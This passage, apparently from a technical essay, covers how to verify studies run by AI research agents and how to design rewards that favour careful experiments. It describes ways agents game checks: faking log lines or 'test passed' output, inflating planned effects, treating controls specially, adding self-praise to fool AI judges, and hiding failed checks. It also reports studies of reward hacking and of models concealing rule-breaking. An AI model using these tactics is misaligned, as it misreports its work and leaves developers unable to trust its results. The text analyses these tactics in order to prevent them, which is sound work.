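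Lakens and DeBruine point out that a machine-readable prediction need not be sensible, and it may also differ from what the researcher meant. One sentence in their article describes a stricter rule than the one in the code, under which neither effect may be demonstrably smaller than 0.2. Suppose the interval for returning trust had run from −0.3 to 0.1. Under the stricter rule, the hypothesis would not be supported, but the code would still count it as supported because of the result for trust. Writing a rule as code makes it unambiguous, but a person still has to check that it is the right rule.

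Existing templates cover only part of what a study of method B needs. The Stage 1 template from the publisher F1000Research has fields for the smallest detectable effect, the rule for ending data collection and the interpretation of each outcome, but none for manipulation checks or positive controls. PCI Registered Reports requires those checks where possible and asks for "precise and exhaustive links" from the research question to the interpretation of each outcome.

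### A complete plan for method B

Suppose that accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and that B should work by making the model's reasoning longer. A developer could give a research agent this plan:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Training with B instead of the old method raises accuracy from 70% to 75% |
| Smallest effect of interest | Five percentage points |
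| Scope | One starting model and one set of 20,000 questions |
| Sample | Eight models per method, each with its own random seed and its own 600 randomly chosen questions |
| Analysis | A two-sided t-test on the 16 scores at the 5% level, with 90% and 95% intervals for the difference |
| Manipulation checks | B's code writes to the log in all eight B runs and in no others. With the same seed and data, the two methods produce different weights after a step in which B should act |
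| Mechanism check | B's models write reasoning at least 20% longer on average |
| Room for a higher score | Under 1% of each method's answers reach the length limit |
| Baseline | A published copy of the old model scores 67–73% on 1,700 separate questions |
| Positive control for the whole experiment | Four models trained with an established method that adds about ten points score significantly higher than four extra models trained the old way |
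| Planted effects | The analysis detects at least 15 of 20 planted five-point gains |
| Negative control | The analysis finds a significant difference in at most 4 of 20 comparisons with no planted gain |
| Repeats | The agent may correct a fault and repeat a failed check once, before anyone sees the main result |

Each model's score has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, which combines 2.1 from training and 1.9 from the choice of questions. The standard error of the difference between two averages of eight scores is therefore 2.8 × √(2/8), or 1.4 points. This gives the study about 92% power to detect a five-point gain, and about the same chance of ruling out such a gain if B has no effect. Asking every model the same questions would be more efficient, but with separate questions, one simple test can account for both kinds of noise.

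The established method is allowed to have a large effect because the planted effects test whether the analysis can detect five points. A sound experiment will pass all the checks that depend on chance about 97% of the time, whether or not B works.

The plan also fixes the conclusion for each pattern of results:

| Required checks | Main result | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any fail | Any | None about B |
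| All pass | 95% interval above 0, 90% interval reaches 5 or more | B helps, perhaps by five points or more |
| All pass | 95% interval above 0, 90% interval below 5 | B helps, but by less than five points |
| All pass | 95% interval includes 0, 90% interval between −5 and 5 | Any effect is smaller than five points |
| All pass | 95% interval includes 0, 90% interval reaches −5 or 5 | Unresolved |
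| All pass | 95% interval below 0 | B lowers accuracy |

The mechanism check is not required. If the reasoning stays short, the agent may still draw these conclusions about B, but none about longer reasoning.

Simulating the plan shows that about one study in six will end unresolved if B really adds 2.5 points. The developer can decide beforehand whether avoiding this weakness is worth more training runs.

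### Which parts can a program verify?

A program can verify most of the numbers in the plan, but not the reasons for choosing them.

| Field | A program can verify | Someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest effect of interest | The agent has not changed it | Whether five points is the right size |
| Sample | The number of models, seeds and questions, and the simulated power | Whether the questions test the ability in question |
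| Manipulation checks | The log contains the right lines, and the weights differ | Whether those lines come from the code that does the work |
| Baseline | The score is in range | Whether the old method received as much tuning as B |
| Planted effects | The number detected | Whether a planted gain resembles a gain from B |
| Conclusions | Every possible result leads to exactly one conclusion | Whether the evidence justifies the wording |

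A program can partly check whether a planted gain resembles a real one by comparing the length and format of the planted answers with those of B's answers. If B's models write 400 words per answer and the planted answers average 150, the control does not test how the marking script handles long answers. But answers have many other features, and only some of them could affect the result. Choosing which to compare requires an idea of how the experiment might go wrong.

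### Verifying the study step by step

A program that sees only the agent's report has to rely on the agent's word for nearly everything in the plan. The AI reviewers in ResearchArena gave lower scores when they could also see the code and logs. The developer therefore needs evidence from a source other than the agent. An independent runner, a program the agent can't control, can collect it in six steps.

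#### 1. Fix the plan

The agent submits its plan and code, and the runner stores a time-stamped copy that the agent cannot alter. The copy exposes later changes to the hypothesis, sample size or thresholds, but not what the agent did before submitting, such as trying ten versions of the experiment and registering the one that worked.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) addresses this problem in a related field. Its template is for people who experiment on AI agents, for example to see how they negotiate, and not for experiments that agents run themselves. But both kinds of experiment are easy to repeat, so a researcher could try many versions and then register whichever one she liked. To show this danger, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The versions differed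 in the language model, the prompt, the question and other choices. Some showed a stronger effect than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

Vaccaro argues that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because expense no longer limits how many variations researchers can try. She is replying to some economists who have argued that it is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. In her template, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. They must also confirm that they have not begun collecting data, though she accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about this.

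PCI Registered Reports distinguishes authors who certify that they have not accessed existing data from those who can prove it. The developer of a research agent does not have to rely on the agent's promise, because the runner can prove this by withholding the 20,000 questions until the agent has submitted its plan. The agent would have to use other questions for any pilot study.

A fixed plan can still allow for surprises. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers will give the model more context if its pilot accuracy is below 20%, and use harder items if it is above 90%. A program can apply such a rule without judgment. For problems nobody foresaw, PCI Registered Reports tells authors to ask for advice before they finish collecting data. An agent could likewise request a change while the main result is still hidden, and the runner would record the request.

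#### 2. Run the checks outside the agent's control

The runner starts the training jobs, gives the models their questions, runs the marking script and records the results. An agent can no longer pass a check by printing "test passed" or writing a score into its code.

The runner still executes the agent's code, which may behave differently in a check than in the main experiment. For example, it could use method B in the one-step trial and skip it in the full training runs. The plan therefore requires a log line from B's code in each of the eight full B runs, and none in the other runs. An agent could fake those lines by putting the logging command outside the code that implements B, so someone has to inspect where the command is.

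The runner can also have bugs, as LIGO's injection software did. Before relying on the runner, the developer should test whether it can distinguish experiments with known faults from experiments without them.

#### 3. Hide the planted effects

The runner should hide from the agent which comparison is real. It first collects answers to the whole question set from the old model, a better model and a worse one. It mixes these answers to create 20 comparisons with a five-point gain and 20 with no gain. It also varies the accuracy within each group by about 2.1 points, to imitate the variation between training runs. Then it adds the real comparison, removes the labels and shuffles all 41.

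This catches faults in marking and analysis, including special treatment of the real comparison. For example, if the agent decides which answers are too garbled to count and discards too many correct ones, it will probably miss planted gains as well. Secrecy matters less if a script that the agent has already submitted makes all these decisions, but the script must not be able to recognize the real comparison either.

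Hidden effects, like the altered answers described earlier, do not reveal faults in training or loading the models. The agent may also recognize the real comparison because B's answers are longer. The developer can test for this by asking another model to pick out the real comparison. A random guess will be right one time in 41, so if the model succeeds much more often over many studies, the planted answers are not realistic enough.

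#### 4. Keep the raw outputs

The runner saves every answer along with the question, the model that produced it and the mark it received. Vaccaro recommends such records for models that researchers use through a company's service, because the company may change a model without changing its version name. Anyone can then mark the answers again, look for ones that the length limit cut off, or discover that a reported score has no saved answers to support it.

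Saved answers can be genuine and still come from the wrong model, and their faults go unnoticed unless someone examines them. A person who reads 60 randomly chosen answers from the 9,600 in the main comparison has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of answers, but only a 26% chance if the fault affects 0.5%. A program could search all 9,600 for faults that the developer already knows about.

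#### 5. Log every attempt

If B is useless and the agent runs the whole study three times, it has about a 14% chance of getting at least one significant result. If every run is logged, a program can compare how many studies the agent started and how many it reported. The log would also contain the history that Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose.

The log doesn't cover anything the agent does outside the runner, such as trying out the experiment from another account. It should record when each score became visible to the agent, because otherwise it can be hard to tell a harmless crash that happened before any score was produced from a run that the agent stopped after seeing a disappointing score.

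#### 6. Compare the report with the plan and the files

A program can recalculate the main result from the saved answers, count the models and questions, and look up which conclusion the plan allows. This catches missing runs, altered thresholds and numbers that don't match the files. The runner could also write the main conclusion.

The rest of the text is harder to check. An agent might correctly report that B adds less than five points on this question set, then write in its summary that B does not improve reasoning. A language model could flag that sentence, though it might also miss it or flag a fair one. Comparing the plan, the code and the report also misses any mistake that all three share, such as using the wrong answer key.

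### Tools for checking plans and papers

Journals have the same difficulty with human authors, because comparing a plan with a paper is slow. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registered information in the previous two years. Reviewers can overlook serious discrepancies. *Transparency in clinical trials*, a uniAKTUELL interview with Cummins, mentions an analysis of 122 trial publications, 62% of which had added, changed or omitted at least one main outcome.

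RegCheck is a free tool that helps with this comparison. The user uploads the plan and the paper and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The software splits both documents into short passages and finds those most relevant to each item. A language model uses these passages to classify the paper as departing from the plan, following it or lacking the necessary information. The report shows the original quotations next to each verdict so the user can check it. A comparison takes up to ten minutes and costs about 40 cents.

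Cummins says in the interview that RegCheck cannot invent quotations, because it copies them from the documents. It could still choose the wrong passage, and the language model could misjudge the right one. Cummins and colleagues found RegCheck generally very accurate in informal use, and it often caught deviations that their own team members had missed. But in January 2026 they were still measuring its error rates and advised users to verify everything. They plan to test whether it agrees with human reviewers as closely as the reviewers agree with one another. They will also run a test with planted effects, inserting inconsistencies into artificial papers and counting how many RegCheck finds.

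Metacheck, formerly called Papercheck, checks papers for particular problems. Rogue Scholar's *Research Transparency Check Update* (2026) reports that it had 26 modules by July 2026. One of them, described in Scienceverse's *Modules*, searches for sentences about statistical power. A language model can then optionally extract details such as the sample size and the expected effect. DeBruine's *Papercheck* (2025) shows results for ten power analyses, only one of which has entries for all six details. The papers may have omitted the other details, or the software may have failed to find them.

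Even if the module finds every detail, it does not show whether an agent justified a small sample by specifying an unrealistically large gain.

Scienceverse's instructions show that an early version of Metacheck displayed a warning that false positives and negatives would occur "at unknown rates". The developers' policy is to test modules on papers that people have coded by hand and to publish the error rates. In July they were still preparing a paper on the modules they had validated. According to Scienceverse's introduction to the tool, they tolerate more errors when an author or editor will consider each suggestion than when the software screens hundreds of papers.

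Automatic scoring of research agents needs the stricter standard. Suppose a tool compares a report with its plan on ten points, and wrongly finds a deviation 5% of the time on each. If the errors are independent, about 40% of reports that followed their plans will be wrongly flagged at least once. An editor could dismiss these errors after reading the quotations, but a program that turns the tool's output directly into a score would count them against the report.

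Neither tool runs an experiment, so if a script loaded the old model twice but the paper described the study as planned, both tools would miss the error. Cummins and colleagues are working on a version of RegCheck that compares the planned analysis with the code. This version would be more useful for research agents, because their code is always available.

### Who should write the checks?

In psychology, reviewers can ask for better checks before a study begins, but AI research has much less experience with this. In an undated column whose newest reference is from 2019, Odd Erik Gundersen examined the websites of the top 20 AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none accepted Registered Reports. He also looked for AI studies among the Registered Reports in *Royal Society Open Science* and found none. Some journals may have changed their policies since.

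Gundersen suggests several obstacles to reviewing a study's plan before its results are known. The extra round of review takes time, and someone else may publish the idea first. Most AI conferences have a single deadline and one round of review, so they cannot easily approve a plan and then wait for the results. The format also suits only studies that test a hypothesis. He still concludes that AI journals should offer it. Deadlines and competition matter little for an agent in training, since another model can review its plan within minutes. But the field has not built up a set of agreed checks for that reviewer to use.

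The agent knows its own code best, so it may foresee faults that nobody else would. But if passing the checks earns a reward, it also benefits from writing checks that are easy to pass. A second model with no stake in the study would not have that incentive, though it might overlook the same faults. If each model misses 30% of faults independently, together they will miss 9%, but they could miss close to 30% if they learned from similar text and so tend to miss the same ones.

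A fixed library of checks tests every agent the same way, and no agent can weaken it. But it will miss faults specific to a new method, and general checks can do poorly on cases their author didn't anticipate. Gwardys's tool, for example, caught most of the bugs he planted but few of the real ones. A human expert can judge whether a control is realistic, but may need an hour for each plan, which is too slow if agents submit thousands.

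The best choice depends on the task:

| Task | Fixed library | Agent | Second model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two training methods | Provides most checks, including the baseline and planted gains | Adds a check inside the new method's code | Looks for missing checks | Sets the smallest effect of interest |
| Remove part of a system | Confirms that the part is gone | Lists what else the removal could affect | Tests for those side effects | Decides which side effects matter |
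| Repeat a published study | Checks the data and settings | Adapts the original study's checks | Compares them with the original paper | Settles what the paper leaves unclear |
| Study something with no known effect | Checks only files and logs | Proposes a positive control | Criticizes the proposal | Approves or redesigns the control |

For routine comparisons like the one on method B, the library should set the minimum checks. The agent could add checks but not remove any. A human would approve the library once and then read only unusual plans, which spreads the work of reviewing over many experiments.

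The second model could also try to defeat the checks by breaking copies of a working experiment, each in a different way. For example, it might load the old model twice, ignore the training setting or reject a tenth of the correct answers. If a broken copy still passes, the checks need improvement. If they catch ten faults out of ten, the developer can be 95% confident only that they catch more than 74% of the faults this model would introduce. The developer should also include faults from real projects, since a model may keep inventing the same few.

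An agent that faces the same library of checks thousands of times in training may learn to pass them without running better experiments. To detect this, the developer can keep some checks out of training and use them only to test the finished agent. If the agent passes the familiar checks much more often than equally difficult new ones, it has probably learned how to pass those particular checks.

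## How should the reward depend on the checks?

After choosing the checks, a developer has to decide how the reward depends on them. She could give the full reward only if a study passes every check, give some points for each check passed, or give more to studies that provide more information. None of these rules depends on whether method B works, but they differ in how much care they encourage.

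### Full reward only if every check passes

Suppose the developer pays R points if a study passes everything and nothing otherwise. A careful study costs the agent C and passes with probability s. A careless study costs c and passes with probability f. The agent expects Rs − C from being careful and Rf − c from being careless, so care pays when

R(s − f) > C − c

With R = 100, C = 30, c = 2 and s = 0.77, the careful study is worth 47 points. The careless study is worth 3 points if f = 0.05. If f = 0.6, it is worth 58 and becomes the better choice, even though it fails four times in ten. The two studies are worth the same when f = 0.49.

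Training tends to find the shortcut that earns the most reward, so f has to describe that shortcut, not an average one. The developer can estimate f for a given fault by running the checks on several copies of an experiment with that fault, each with new data. If she tests five copies and the checks catch all of them, she can be 95% confident that f is below 0.45 for that fault.

Raising the reward also helps. With f = 0.6, the agent does better by being careful once R exceeds about 165. Only the ratio of the reward to the penalty on computing time matters, so reducing the penalty has the same effect. Falck and colleagues avoided such a penalty when they trained Faraday to replicate published figures. They gave it a fixed hour for each task in the final stages, and warned it that it would lose marks for scaling down an experiment unnecessarily. If unused time is worth nothing to the agent,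 C − c is close to zero and the agent does better by being careful whenever s is larger than f. Removing the penalty in this way is probably the easiest remedy, although careful studies that run out of time will lower s.

### The price of strictness

If the checks depend on chance, requiring a study to pass all of them denies the reward to some sound studies. A sound study that has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent checks has only a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of passing all five, which is the value of s used above. With ten such checks, 40% of sound studies would earn nothing.

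More checks also stop more careless studies, but not always enough of them. A careless study that passes each check 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five. Adding checks of the same quality widens the gap between s and f up to 13 checks, where the gap is largest at 0.26. The example needs a gap of 0.28, so no number of these checks would make care worthwhile. A single check that passes 95% of sound studies and 5% of careless ones gives a gap of 0.90.

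Removing chance failures can help as much as catching more faults. The plan for method B passes about 97% of sound studies because many of its checks do not depend on chance and the others allow for some random variation. With s = 0.97 and f = 0.6, the careful study is worth 67 points and the careless one 58, so the careful study is the better choice even though the checks are weak.

### Points for each check

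Now suppose each of the five checks earns 20 points. A careless study always passes four of them but has only a 5% chance of passing the fifth, which requires detecting planted gains and so needs many questions. On average, the careless study earns 81 points and the careful study earns 95. After costs, the careless study is worth 79 and the careful one 65. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the careless study is worth 3 and the careful one 47.

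This happens in practice when developers train language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a second model uses to score answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using the sum of the points for each criterion as the reward. The model's score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by physicians to test whether the answer made the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt.

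Giving credit for a group of criteria only when the answer met all of them recovered about a third of the loss. The wording of the criteria stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of adding up points. The paper's full method also cancels a group's credit for certain serious failures, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model. An AI judge did the scoring, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

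The paper also shows how to spot the problem before training. It reports how the reward changed when answers to 300 medical cases were edited. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could run the same test on a finished study of method B by cutting it from 1,670 questions to 100 and comparing the lost reward with the cost saved.

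*AdvancedIF* (2025) compared the rules directly while training a model to follow complicated instructions. The model began with a score of 51.4. It reached 58.1 when it earned a reward only for meeting every criterion, and 53.6 when it earned a share for each one. The test itself counted only responses that met every criterion, which favors the strict rule. Even so, the shared reward did better on one of the three types of task, by 64.4 to 56.4. (The paper gives an average of 55.7 for an even mix of the two rules, but the three scores it lists for the mix average 52.8.)

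The best argument for points is that they help at the start of training, when few attempts pass every check. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that partial credit lets training distinguish bad, partial and nearly complete answers. Falck and colleagues compared eight attempts at each task. If 5% of an agent's studies pass every check, about two thirds of such groups will contain no success. Under the all-or-nothing rule, rewards within those groups would differ only by cost, so training would favor the cheapest study.

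The strict rule also gives an agent that often fails the checks little reward for improving on one check at a time. If the agent passes each of five checks half the time, learning to pass one of them reliably adds 3 points to its expected reward under the strict rule and 10 under the points rule. Once it passes each of the other four 95% of the time, the same improvement adds 41 points under the strict rule and still 10 under the points rule. A developer could therefore start with the points rule and switch to the strict rule later.

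The developer could also require some checks and give extra points for others. *V-Rubrics* (2026) gives partial credit for desirable features and cancels it for a confirmed serious failure, but not for a technical error in the marking system. For method B, the developer could require the manipulation checks, the baseline and the planted gains, and give extra points for the mechanism check. A crash in the independent runner should not count as a failed check.

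Faraday's reward was an average of five scores, so a zero for integrity alone would have taken away only a fifth of the total. But Falck and colleagues also told it that fabricated results would score zero, and their sample rubrics penalise fabrication under other criteria too. According to their AI judge, the trained agent roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 on integrity, so there is no sign that averaging taught it to cheat. The judge is an imperfect guide, though. On ten tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, its rankings correlated at 0.19 with those of human experts, whose rankings correlated at 0.30 with one another.

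### Paying for information

An all-or-nothing reward treats every passing study alike, whether it barely passes or has far more data than it needs. The developer could instead pay for the amount of uncertainty that a study should remove. If she thinks it equally likely that B adds five points and that it does nothing, learning the answer for certain is worth one bit of information. A study with a 5% false positive rate provides, on average,

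I = H(q) − ½[H(power) + H(0.05)]

where q is the average of the power and 0.05, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how uncertain an event of probability p is.

| Questions per model | Power | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 0.01 bits |
| 610 | 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 1,250 | 80% | 0.48 bits |
| 1,670 | 90% | 0.62 bits |
| 2,920 | 99% | 0.82 bits |

This removes the advantage of splitting a budget into many tiny studies. At 100 points per bit, 17 comparisons with 100 questions each earn about 22 points in total, while one comparison with 1,700 questions earns about 63.

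The payment has to depend on how much information the developer expects from the plan, not on how far the result changes her mind. Suppose she gives B a one-in-ten chance of working. With 90% power, a significant result would provide 1.35 bits and a null result 0.10, so paying for the actual change would make a discovery worth almost 14 times as much as a null result. Paying for the expected 0.27 bits whether the result is significant, null or unresolved keeps the reward result-blind.

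This rule gives the agent less reason to pick easy questions, because the expected information is lower when the answer is already nearly certain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists picking easy questions among the ways research agents exploit their rewards. But the agent must not set the starting odds, or it could put them at 50/50 for every question.

Since a well-planned study can still be broken, the developer should pay for information only after the study passes the required checks.

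### What happens if the agent can try again?

With unlimited independent attempts, the agent will eventually pass and collect R whichever kind of study it runs, so only the cost matters. A study that passes with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. Care therefore pays only if

C/s < c/f

In the example with f = 0.05, the careful route uses about 39 points (30/0.77) and the careless route uses 40 (2/0.05). The careful route is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from 44 points to 1. Raising the reward, R, no longer helps, because R does not appear in the condition.

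If the developer allows n attempts, the expected value is [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × (R − cost/p), where "cost" is the cost of one attempt:

| Attempts allowed | Careful study | Careless study, f = 0.05 | Careless study, f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 3 | 58 |
| 2 | 58 | 6 | 81 |
| 10 | 61 | 24 | 97 |
| Unlimited | 61 | 60 | 97 |

When the checks are good, one repeat increases the advantage of care from 44 points to 52, because most careful studies that fail by chance will pass the second time. Further repeats mainly help the careless agent. When the checks are weak, even one repeat reduces the advantage of care.

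These figures assume that chance can change the result from one attempt to the next. That is reasonable for a study with too few questions, but a script that always loads the old model will fail the same check every time, so retries mostly help an agent that relies on luck.

#### Charging for attempts

The developer could charge the agent a fee for each attempt. With a fee of 10 points and f = 0.05, the agent would spend an average of 52 points on the careful route and 240 on the careless one, so it would have no reason to be careless. But a fee can't make up for weak checks. With f = 0.6, the fee would have to exceed 97 points for the careful route to take fewer points than the careless one, and the agent would then spend about 165 points to earn 100.

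Economists and statisticians use a similar calculation for drug approval. In the model of *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), a company that may know its drug is useless decides whether to pay for a trial. The regulator sets the rewards in advance so that a company with a useless drug expects no profit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) credits the economist Aleksey Tetenov with linking the acceptable rate of false positives to the ratio of cost to profit. If we replace the useless drug with a careless study, the expected reward from a single attempt must not exceed its cost, or Rf ≤ c. Here Rf is 5 and c is 2, so the developer needs either a fee of at least 3 points or checks that careless studies pass at most 2% of the time.

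#### Counting every attempt

Another option is to base the reward on the share of attempts that pass, calculated from the runner's log. The agent can still raise this share by choosing when to stop. If it stops after its first pass, a careless study with f = 0.05 will have an average share of about 16%, not 5%.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) designs rewards that remain safe no matter when the agent stops. The agent pays an entry fee, and each new piece of data raises or lowers a running score that starts at 1. If the treatment doesn't work, the chance that the score ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*. The regulator can promise payments for reaching chosen levels, as long as the payments divided by their levels add up to no more than the fee. For a fee of 10 points, it could pay 50 at level 10 and another 500 at level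 100, since 50/10 + 500/100 = 10.

These rewards are given for evidence that a treatment works, so they are not result-blind. But a developer could apply the same mathematics to planted gains, which would give a score that does not depend on what the study finds about B. Suppose she wants to rule out studies with only 32% power, such as the one whose script marks half the answers at random. Each planted gain that the study detects multiplies the score by 0.90/0.32, and each one it misses multiplies the score by 0.10/0.68. Five detections in a row take the score past 100. A study with 32% power or less has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many new planted gains the agent requests.

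### How can an agent game the checks?

An agent can raise its chance of passing the checks without making its experiment more informative. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures such behavior by giving agents difficult tasks, including mathematical research, and opportunities to cheat. In small preliminary experiments for *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents cheated less when they had strict instructions to follow a scientific process and less freedom to depart from it. The developer can also make the reward harder to exploit.

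#### Easy controls and inflated effects

An agent that helps write the checks may propose ones that are easy to pass. The developer can require a minimum list of checks and controls of a realistic size, and can also test a check by removing what it is supposed to detect. *MetaRubric* (2026) does this with written answers, deleting the evidence a criterion requires and seeing whether the judge still gives credit. For method B, the developer could remove B's code from the training program and confirm that the manipulation check fails. This tests the check against only one fault, and the agent may find another that the check misses.

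The agent may also inflate the effect it plans for, as in the earlier example of a 16-point gain. If the developer rewards only information about a five-point gain, that 140-question study earns about 2 points instead of 62. But she then has to choose a sensible effect for every research question, sometimes in a field the agent knows better than she does.

*Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that one common reward encourages the agent to exaggerate the effect it claims. The reward grows with how much better the data fit the claimed effect than no effect. If the true effect is one standard deviation, an agent that claims one standard deviation expects to earn 2.7 times its entry cost, and an agent that claims two expects to earn 7.4 times. Understating the noise can be profitable too. An agent that claims a standard deviation 20%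 too small and an effect of one true standard deviation earns about 1.55 times its entry cost on average, even if the treatment does nothing.

Ramdas constructs alternative rewards under which the agent does best by reporting the true average effect, even if it doesn't know how noisy the data are. These rewards would be useful for learning what the agent expects from B, but they wouldn't determine the smallest effect that matters, which depends on what the developer needs. They also assume that someone can verify the experiment. Ramdas calls strategic manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle".

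#### Special treatment of the control

An agent that can recognize the control may run it carefully and neglect the main comparison. The developer can hide which comparison is real, and can also vary the checks during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method from *Rubric Dropout* (2026) that randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the list the model optimizes for keeps changing. Falck and colleagues went further and hid the whole rubric from Faraday.

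Under the all-or-nothing rule, leaving out required checks reduces the advantage of careful studies over careless ones. If the developer uses each of the five checks only half the time, the careless study that has trouble with only one of them will pass about 53% of the time, and the advantage of care will fall from 44 points to about 8. The developer would do better to run every check and vary its content, for example by choosing new questions and new planted answers. Hiding the checks completely also makes it harder for an honest agent to plan for them. The developer could tell the agent what kinds of checks to expect without revealing the particular cases.

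#### False reports of passing

In early experiments for *AdvancedIF*, the model added phrases such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the AI judge. The researchers trained a better judge and added criteria that penalised such self-praise. The independent runner stops a research agent from passing most checks this way, but a judge still has to decide whether the report claims more than the evidence supports.

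*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how models exploit such judges. At regular intervals during training, three stronger models re-marked the criteria that a model had newly received credit for. When a weak judge supplied the reward on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A stronger judge is therefore worth using, though it will still give some credit that the work doesn't deserve.

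The most common mistake was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. This suggests that the judge should mark each requirement separately, and a program should then decide whether the study has passed them all.

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward worse work if the list of criteria is incomplete. On medical questions, strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 85.8% of cases when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's in 78.4% of cases when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. A research agent could learn to produce every required log and control while putting less effort into anything the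 checks don't cover.

### What should an honestly reported failure earn?

An agent has a reason to hide a failed check if reporting it earns no reward, but the checks no longer encourage care if a failure earns the full reward. The reward for a failed check, r, should therefore be somewhere in between, and the same kind of inequality gives its limits.

Suppose an agent that hides a failure earns R if the failure goes unnoticed, which has probability h, and nothing otherwise. If reporting the failure earns r, the agent earns more on average by reporting it when r > hR. For example, if R is 100 points and one hidden failure in ten goes unnoticed, r must be above 10 points.

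But careless studies can also fail and collect r. Care now pays only if

(R − r)(s − f) > C − c

With f = 0.05, r must be below about 61. Setting r to 20 satisfies both conditions, making the careful study worth 52 points and the careless one 22. With f = 0.6, no value of r satisfies both conditions.

Even 20 points would be too many if the agent could claim them repeatedly. Fifteen careless studies use the same resources as one careful study and would earn a net 330 points. The developer should therefore award points for a reported failure only once per assigned question, and subtract them from the reward if a later attempt passes. The agent would then gain nothing by breaking its experiment to report the fault.

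If the developer penalized agents for hiding failures, the reward for reporting them could be smaller. If an agent loses 20 points when it is caught hiding a failure, it does better by reporting the failure, even when the report earns nothing. However, the developer may penalize an agent that did not know about the failure.

The runner already has the results of the planned checks, so the agent has little chance of hiding them. Rewarding disclosure matters more for faults that only the agent has noticed, such as duplicate questions in the test set. If nine in ten such faults would otherwise go undiscovered, the reward for reporting one must exceed 90 points for the agent to gain by being honest, far more than the limit of 61.

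OpenAI has tested a different approach that could help with these faults. After a model completes a task, it writes a "confession" listing the instructions it followed and broke, and earns a separate reward for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the model keeps its original reward even if it admits to cheating. A research agent could therefore report the duplicate questions, keep the reward it would probably have received anyway, and earn a bonus. The developer would reward a faulty study, but she would know not to trust it. She should give the same bonus for an accurate report that nothing went wrong, or the agent would have a reason to create faults to confess.

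Barak and colleagues argue that a model will usually find it easier to confess honestly than to deceive whoever grades the confession, because a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so. They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences, and the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rules. Yet the same judge graded the confessions, and their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In OpenAI's stress tests, models broke a rule and then hid it in 4.4% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*.

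Confessions reveal misconduct but don't prevent it, because cheating still earns the original reward. They also work less well when the model is confused. An agent that didn't notice that its script loaded the old model twice can't report the error, so the developer still needs the checks.

Reporting a disappointing result is different from reporting a failed check, and should earn the full reward if the experiment was sound. Faraday's rubrics partly do this. In one sample rubric, an agent can earn top marks for a result that differs from the published one because it had to scale down the experiment, if it still shows the comparison and clearly states the limitation. Falck and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly rewrite another agent's instructions after reading the judge's feedback. The final version included the advice that "an honest miss scores far better than a manufactured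 match" and a warning that admitting to a substitute for the real experiment would earn no credit for fidelity to the paper's method.

Faraday's training tasks came mostly from well-regarded papers, so the expected result was usually right. Falck and colleagues say that a wider range of papers would require judges that can detect when a published result does not replicate. Otherwise, an agent that did everything correctly would lose points because the original paper was wrong.
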